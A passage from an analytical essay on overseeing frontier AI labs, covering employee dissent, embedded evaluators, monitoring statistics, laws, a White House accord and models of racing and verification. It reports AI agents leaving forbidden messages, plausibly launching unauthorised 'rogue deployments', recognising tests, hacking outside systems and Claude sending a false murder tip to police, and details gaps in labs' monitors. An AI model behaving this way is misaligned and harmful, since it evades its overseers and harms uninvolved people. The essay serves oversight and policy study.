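If the formal process fails, employees can object in public or leave. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, had helped train models at both OpenAI and Anthropic. A few days after he resigned, Amodei called for a slowdown, and the heads of other labs supported him. Coxon's warning may have helped, but the lab heads were already under pressure from the Hugging Face incident and the July open letter, whose signatories included 394 OpenAI employees.

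Coxon's resignation didn't stop a training run. People who resign lose their access to the lab, so they can't follow up on their warnings, and they can resign only once. If the most worried researchers keep leaving, those who remain may be less likely to object next time.

Staff have more power if they act together. In 2023, OpenAI's employees forced their board to bring back their chief executive. But a large group might find it harder to unite over a danger that only a few specialists can judge, especially if stopping would cost them money.

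Objecting from inside may also be getting harder. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation. Wang had co-led the company's work on safety cases.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Safety Advisory Group that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They deny being the source of a leak to The Information and say they followed the working norms of the time, though they acknowledge that several versions of events are circulating. Even if OpenAI had good grounds to fire them, employees who can't tell which contacts with outside experts are allowed will probably be more cautious about raising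 a concern.

Rosenbacke and colleagues compare the protection objectors need to the cord on a Toyota production line, which any worker can pull to stop the factory without being punished. They want decisions to be challenged by someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the decision going ahead. An independent supervisor would know the challenger's name, but the public wouldn't. OpenAI's dissent reports give objectors a formal role in the process and require the training team to answer. But the objectors still work for OpenAI, which has just fired one of the people who led its work on safety cases.

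## What outsiders can see of unreleased research

Unlike employees who object, outside evaluators don't depend on the lab for their jobs, but they can judge only what the lab shows them. Until recently, that was usually a nearly finished model. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside organisations test early versions of its models before deployment. Such tests can catch problems before release, but they come too late if the lab's own staff are already using the model.

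Apollo Research studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists what these tests miss. Long before release, a model could start unauthorised copies of itself inside the lab or tamper with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the lab's monitors and procedures, which a test of the model doesn't cover. Models also increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them.

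### The models inside the labs

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that the labs' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. The agents couldn't yet have made such a deployment hard to shut down, though METR expected that to change within months. In May, agents at OpenAI began leaving one another forbidden messages.

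Labs increasingly use these agents to do AI research. By August, Anthropic had about 30,000 of them doing research and engineering at any one time, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines "handoff" as a lab's gradual transfer of its research to AI agents, which take over the work first, then the checking of the work, and finally the decisions. Anthropic estimates that Claude now leads 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a general request while people supervise and approve the result. People still set the broad direction and authorise the most important steps, such as large training runs.

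Nobody outside the labs has a regular measure of how far internal models are ahead of released ones, because labs report on individual models when they release them. Measuring the gap in months also understates how far behind the public is if research is speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. If the company used a model internally for three months before releasing it, the public would be behind by about six months of progress at the earlier pace.

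The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose this removal. Pistillo and colleagues point out that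 a planned check of how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety was also dropped midway through the assessment.

Some of what Anthropic left out of an earlier public document would have been of little use to a competitor but would have helped readers judge how close the company was to a danger threshold. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was also just below two, and the company thought it more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that the overall acceleration might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

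METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but METR thinks those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Access to the underlying data also lets evaluators catch mistakes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based on the evidence in the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests.

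### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI. On 16 November the company named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Known terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment and controls | Six people for four months; two public reports |
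| Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models | Training runs, through the models' internals | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far; later, the monitors | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only |

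The subjects are well chosen, since OpenAI's monitors and training both played a part in the Hugging Face incident. But the access is narrower than Altman promised. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

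None of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, as Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complains in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial with them. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen.

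The restriction on talking to staff is serious. An assessor who could read every team's messages might have connected the warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in, while one limited to a list of approved interviews could have done so only by luck.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes another of Apollo's terms, under which Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

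OpenAI's protocols also cover disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI provides the computing power and workspace. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR relies on donations and accepts no fees, but that the labs give it access and free use of their models. Goodfire's position is more awkward because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which Mowshowitz counts in its favour, though he thinks its role looks much like contract work.

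Even an unpaid evaluator needs the lab to invite it back. METR acknowledges that this affected its report on the four labs. It let companies withdraw without anyone finding out, avoided inviting comparisons between them, and left out some unflattering claims that it could neither defend solidly nor connect closely to the risk. One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

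Anthropic has promised broader access than OpenAI. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of Anthropic's internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and check the company's published figures. Anthropic has one finished assessment so far, which METR carried out in the autumn without unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models. OpenAI's assessors have only just started.

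### What an evaluator can do about a problem

None of the published terms lets an assessor stop a training run or a release. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can go to the company's executives and, if that fails, directly to the Safety and Security Committee. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings. It can halt a release, so an assessor might stop one indirectly by convincing the committee.

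Transluce can publish its findings about released models once OpenAI has had a chance to request redactions, but it can't publish results about internal-only models. If it found that such a model was deceiving its developers, it could warn OpenAI and the committee but not the public. This ban would have covered the main model behind the Hugging Face break-in, so the most relevant findings would have stayed private.

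*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is standard for security flaws, which attackers could exploit. It makes less sense for a finding that management ignored a warning, because attackers can't exploit that.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on the labs' decisions. A lab could address this by promising not to resume a run until it had answered an assessor's objection in writing. OpenAI's training guidelines already require something similar when an employee writes a dissent report.

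### Legal duties

As signed in September 2025, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law forbids retaliation against employees who assess or manage these risks and report a serious danger, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to report. But the summaries and incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so officials may learn of a problem without the public finding out.

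New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. Its duties begin on 1 January 2027. In Europe, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to share safety reports on their models with the EU's AI Office. They also agree to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and not to retaliate against workers who take concerns to the authorities. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act on which it is based is binding.

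Pistillo and colleagues find that these laws, and the main American bills, mostly don't require labs to disclose how much of their research and decision-making AI has taken over. California may be the first to change this. In November the state's Government Operations Agency recommended requiring labs to report how far they have automated their research, in reports similar to those Anthropic publishes voluntarily. The governor had signed a law in September on independent organisations that would verify AI safety.

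### Measuring the pace of research

Without a common measure, labs assess their own progress. In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) notes that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result.

Anthropic proposes to publish how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how it divides its computing power. The first measure is an average, so it doesn't show how AI's share varies between projects. If Claude leads 26% of the work, it might be leading about a quarter of every project, with people involved throughout, or running about a quarter of the projects from start to finish. The published figure would be the same in both cases, though the second is much closer to AI building its own successor.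 Pistillo and colleagues therefore want labs to report each kind of task separately and to flag any line of research in which AI leads every step.

Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of its agents' work a week, or one to two in every thousand, so the agents produce roughly 50 to 100 million. People read about 50 a week, which is one in every 2,000 flagged transcripts and one in every one to two million overall. Most of the work is routine, so this small share isn't alarming in itself, but it means that oversight depends almost entirely on the monitors. The figures also cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform, so a lab could look well supervised while riskier work ran elsewhere.

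Computing power is easier to count, but its use is easy to mislabel. A lab could classify an experiment as safety research even if it also made the model more capable, and only someone familiar with the experiment could dispute the label. This is why it matters that the check dropped out of METR's assessment.

OpenAI's published perplexity trend is another measure of pace. Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Labs rarely share such curves, which can show progress without revealing the method behind it. But a lab could leave its newest model off the chart, and perplexity doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning.

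Pistillo and colleagues, most of them at Apollo Research, propose testing the checks on the agents' work. They would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, and count how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security tests screeners in a similar way, by projecting fake weapons onto their X-ray images. Apollo has tested monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI like this, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers. A lab could still cheat by planting easy flaws or warning its reviewers, so outsiders would have to choose the flaws and the timing. Apollo would presumably be hired for some of this work, which is a reason to let other organisations do it too.

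Another proposal is that labs report how long they take to notice, review and fix a problem. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person started to investigate three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Anthropic reports that its reviews almost always happen within a week. If an incident set off 5,000 alarms and reviewers handled 50 a week, they would need almost two years to review them all. These times cover only problems that set off an alarm, so a lab whose monitors missed the worst problems could still report excellent times.

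AI can now produce research much faster than people can read it. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow. One person would need roughly 4,000 years to read everything the agents wrote. A computer could check the proof, but there is no comparable way to check that an agent's plan for training its successor is safe.

Finally, labs could list the decisions they will never leave to AI, such as approving a large training run or weakening the monitors. But a signature doesn't guarantee that a person made the decision. In a recent trial, people's AI agents were secretly told to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. Pistillo and colleagues would therefore mix bad proposals in with the agents' real ones and count how many of the bad ones the managers reject.

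### Secrecy and the government's own tests

Labs have good reasons to keep some of this secret. A detailed account of which methods had sped up Anthropic's research would help its rivals, including those abroad, speed up theirs. A description of gaps in a lab's monitoring would help spies, and perhaps also the agents being monitored if it ended up in their training data. METR's work shows that an evaluator can publish a conclusion about risk while withholding the technical evidence for it. Readers then have to trust the evaluator, which is hard if the lab chose it and can decline to invite it back.

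Pistillo and colleagues suggest that labs make confidential disclosures to the government, checked by independent assessors. This would protect trade secrets and give the information to a body that has the power to act on it. But the government would then hold the secrets, and could make important decisions without explaining them. In June, for instance, the US government asked OpenAI to start with a limited release of GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the model went first to a small group of trusted partners whose participation the company had disclosed to the government.

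The government has also kept secret the voluntary testing framework created under the June executive order. On 9 September, 28 advocacy groups from the left and the right asked President Trump to publish it. They accepted that officials might need to withhold some parts for security or confidentiality, but argued that the public should know the rules because early access to frontier models gives the government power to restrict what everyone else can use. They added that a framework known only to the largest companies puts smaller and open-source labs at a disadvantage, and that Congress can't write good legislation on testing without seeing how the government tests now.

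The groups have the better case on procedure. If officials published their test questions, labs could train models to pass them, and publishing a description of the most dangerous abilities might help people misuse them. Neither risk arises from publishing who decides, how long they have, what standard they apply and how a company can appeal.

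## Whether rival labs and governments can slow down together

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the government's main agreement with the labs. Unlike the government's testing framework, which is secret, the accord is public. It is one page long, plus signatures. It is the closest the leading American labs have come to a joint agreement, and it sets no limit on how fast they develop AI.

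### The White House accord

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company promised four layers of controls and audits:

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep the models from hacking into other systems
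- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure the company fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. The signed text leaves open the possibility of making the four layers a legal requirement later, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

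The accord sets no penalties or deadlines and doesn't require companies to publish their audit results. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. A company could break its commitment to appoint an auditor without breaking the law.

OpenAI already had a safety committee on its board, and Anthropic had already promised to admit embedded evaluators, so Meta and xAI probably have to change more to comply with the accord. But Zuckerberg and Musk choose their companies' directors, which makes it hard for a board committee at either company to be independent of them.

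The accord also leaves unclear how much power the internal team should have. Companies must "empower" the team, but they don't have to let it stop a training run. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models by the time Brockman signed, but the accord did not call for the other labs to do the same.

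Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord a start. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it as a path towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race would reduce the risks.

Within weeks, the government was describing one part of this self-regulation as compulsory. Anthropic disclosed in October that Claude had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police and interfered with government websites. Trump's Super Intelligence Force then declared that companies must report such incidents and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*). The demand applies after an incident, so it doesn't slow labs down beforehand.

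### The labs' own standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own safety standards body, without government oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It may be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

A body run by labs will probably start with practices its members already follow. It could still help labs coordinate their pace by developing a common test of capability, which they would need before agreeing to stop at the same threshold. But the three founders would also need Meta and xAI to accept the test, and neither is helping to set up the body.

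### Why a pledge on speed would unravel

Suppose the labs also promised to slow down to the pace that is best for them as a group. In Gan's baseline, with three labs, each would gain by breaking that promise even if it trusted the others to keep theirs. At the promised pace, each lab would devote only 0.06% of its computing power to capability research, and one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.25%. Each lab counts only a third of that reduction, or about 0.08%, but would gain about 2.75% by secretly finishing a month sooner, mostly from better odds of winning the prize.

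If one lab kept its promise anyway, it would achieve less than a third of what a common rule would. The table starts from a race in which all three labs put 50% of their computing power into research and the risk of catastrophe is 75%.

| Research share of the lab that slows down | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab slows down | Risk if all three do | Part of the common rule's benefit achieved |
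| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The rivals slow down a little because, with one competitor almost out of the race, each has nearly a 50% chance of winning instead of 33%. By Gan's formula, another month's lead is then worth about 2.3% to each of them, down from 2.5%. But if the prize were smaller compared with what a lab keeps without winning, a small cut by one lab would make its rivals speed up instead.

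About four-fifths of the fall in hazard in the table's top row comes from the restrained lab's own models, and the rest from its rivals slowing down. This is because Gan assumes that all three labs are equally dangerous at the same speed. If the lab that slows down is the most careful one, it was causing less than a third of the danger, so its restraint reduces the hazard by less than the table shows. That supports Karnofsky's view that a careful lab that stops mostly gives up its place.

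The labs in Gan's model also can't punish a lab that breaks its pledge, but the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can. A pledge with good inspections might therefore survive without a law, but a pledge without inspections is weak in both models.

### Why more safety work does less than a speed limit

The accord could still reduce risk by making labs do more safety work. Gan estimates this effect by assuming that every lab must spend more of its computing power on safety research but can still choose its speed.

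| Computing power for safety research | Racing labs' share for capability research | Risk when labs race | Risk under a common rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Spending five times as much on safety would still leave the risk above 50%. Safer models make another month of delay less valuable, so labs give up some of the added safety to go faster. A shared rule that delayed the labs by up to 12 months would lower the risk to 47% without any additional safety research.

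These results depend heavily on how Gan models safety research. He assumes that half of what labs normally learn about safety needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half grows with the square root of the computing power they use. Five times as much computing power therefore makes them learn only

0.5 + 0.5 × √5 ≈ 1.6

times as fast. If safety research scaled better than that, requiring more of it would lower the risk further.

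He probably also overstates how much labs would speed up. In the bottom row, the labs use a quarter of their computing power for safety and the rest for capability research, which leaves none for serving the customers whose money a real lab needs.

The benefit of coordinating also depends on how dangerous the race is. A common rule lowers the risk by 69 percentage points if the risk at full speed is 75%, but by 21 points if it is 25%.

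Gan acknowledges that his model doesn't measure how well monitoring and oversight work. An auditor who had connected the warning signs at OpenAI in May could have made the company's tests safer without any new research. So the accord could reduce risk by more than the table suggests, but a lab that passed every audit would still gain by going faster.

### When slowing down counts as collusion

American competition law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the reason. They judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. A prosecutor could see an agreement between labs to train models more slowly as a way to hold back better products and keep selling the old ones, even if the labs describe it as a safety measure.

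Both worries have precedents. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing to hold back research on pollution controls, and they settled that year. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was needed to protect public safety.

Even the accord may carry some legal risk. Gan cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that the companies' regular meetings to set standards may raise antitrust concerns. He also cites Justice Department guidance that applies the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures and standards work under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act.

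Gan argues that a limit on research should be distinguished from an agreement on prices or output. Labs that do less research can use the freed chips to serve customers, so they might sell more of their existing models. But customers would wait longer for better models, and because Gan's model has no prices, he can't show whether customers would gain overall. He therefore doesn't claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

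The labs can reduce the legal risk in several ways. They can cooperate only on safety, as in the accord, which is easiest to defend but doesn't slow development. Each can also slow down independently and explain why in public, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. That is lawful as long as they haven't agreed to do it, but each can speed up again at any time.

Labs that want to agree on a pace of development can first ask the Justice Department to review the proposed agreement and state whether it intends to sue. Under the Defense Production Act, the President can also sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, which gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. A law that limits the pace of development, as Amodei has proposed, would offer the strongest protection, because companies that obey a legal limit don't have to agree on one among themselves.

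A law faces the greatest political obstacles. Trump opposes new federal legislation on AI, and according to Duball, House Speaker Mike Johnson considers the solutions in an earlier congressional report "rendered obsolete" by advances in the technology. A sponsored agreement wouldn't need Congress. Trump has already brought the heads of five frontier labs together, and could ask them for an agreement on pace if he wanted one.

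### Restraint between the US and China

Even a lawful agreement between American labs wouldn't bind Chinese ones. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan finds that a country that slows down alone is exposed to foreign progress, and that domestic limits can even raise global risk. Two countries both gain if they slow down together, but only as long as each can detect the other's secret advances in time to respond.

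Monitoring has to be good enough to deter cheating, and it can't cost more than either country gains from the agreement. The time available to respond shrinks as the two countries' computing power grows, so the monitoring has to improve, and at some point it costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's example, where the leading country starts with a window of 12 months, voluntary cooperation can last until month 18.9, so negotiators who took two years to agree on terms would finish too late. Cheaper monitoring, faster responses and verified safety commitments would give them longer.

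The gap in computing power between the US and China makes the terms of a slowdown harder to settle. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations scientific panel's estimate that the US has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%. If a treaty froze both countries at their present levels, China would have to accept a permanent five-to-one disadvantage. If it set the same limit for both, the US would have to give up most of its lead. A limit on how capable a model either country may train would avoid some of these problems, but the US could use its additional chips to exceed that limit faster if the treaty collapsed.

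The two governments are also building separate institutions. By Tanner and colleagues' count, 29 countries have signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization, and 24 have joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure the supply of chips and rare earths. All 193 members of the United Nations were invited to its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, but the US took part only at working level, and the dialogue currently has a mandate for only one more meeting.

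The US–China hotline for AI incidents, which dates from September 2026, is a more practical step. After an accident, such as an American lab's agents breaking into a Chinese hospital's computers, officials could use it to explain that nobody had ordered an attack. But the hotline doesn't limit what either country builds, and an official who wanted to hide a project could avoid mentioning it.

### What inspectors could and couldn't find

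Large computing sites are the easiest thing to check. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on a single analysis, which found it possible to detect sites with computing power equal to about 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip introduced in 2022. The analysis doesn't establish the smallest site that could be detected. The paper also leaves open how well a government could hide a site, how the US and China would check each other's enforcement, and what should happen if one of them found a violation.

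A site of that size is small by today's standards. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice a training run might use 40% of that. Leading models take roughly 10²⁷ operations to train, so 10,000 of these chips would need

10²⁷ ÷ (10,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about eight years. A country that wanted to match the frontier secretly with today's methods would therefore need a much larger site, or many hidden ones working together.

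If researchers found an algorithm that needed a tenth of the computing power, the same hidden site could train the model in under ten months. Inspectors can count chips, and they have a chance of tracking where new ones go because only a few companies make the most advanced chips. But they can't see a researcher's new idea, or easily tell whether a visible data centre is serving customers or testing a better way to train models.

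This is why MIRI's proposed treaty would restrict research as well as chips. But checking what researchers are working on means relying partly on what people say. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, which concluded that polygraphs aren't accurate enough for screening employees. Whistleblowers and inspectors who can interview staff may do better, though they would have far more freedom in some countries than in others.

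A treaty that covered only computing power could still slow development by stopping the largest training runs. But it would get weaker as algorithms improved, so negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit or accept that developers could do dangerous work at smaller and smaller sites.

### An event that would show coordination working

To show that rival labs can slow down together, a lab would have to give up a chance to get ahead, because regular meetings and published standards would show only that labs can talk to each other.

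Suppose two labs announce the same capability limit in advance. One reaches it and stops. The other could overtake the first within weeks but also stops at the limit, and outside evaluators with access to both labs' computing records confirm that neither has secretly continued. If both pauses lasted several months, and neither lab had just had an accident that gave it its own reasons to stop, the agreement would be the most likely explanation. The pauses of 2026 don't meet this test, because OpenAI and Anthropic each acted separately after their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

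Between governments, the equivalent would be for one country to accept the other's request to inspect a suspicious computing site on its territory, and to shut down any forbidden work the inspectors found, even though that work might have put it ahead.
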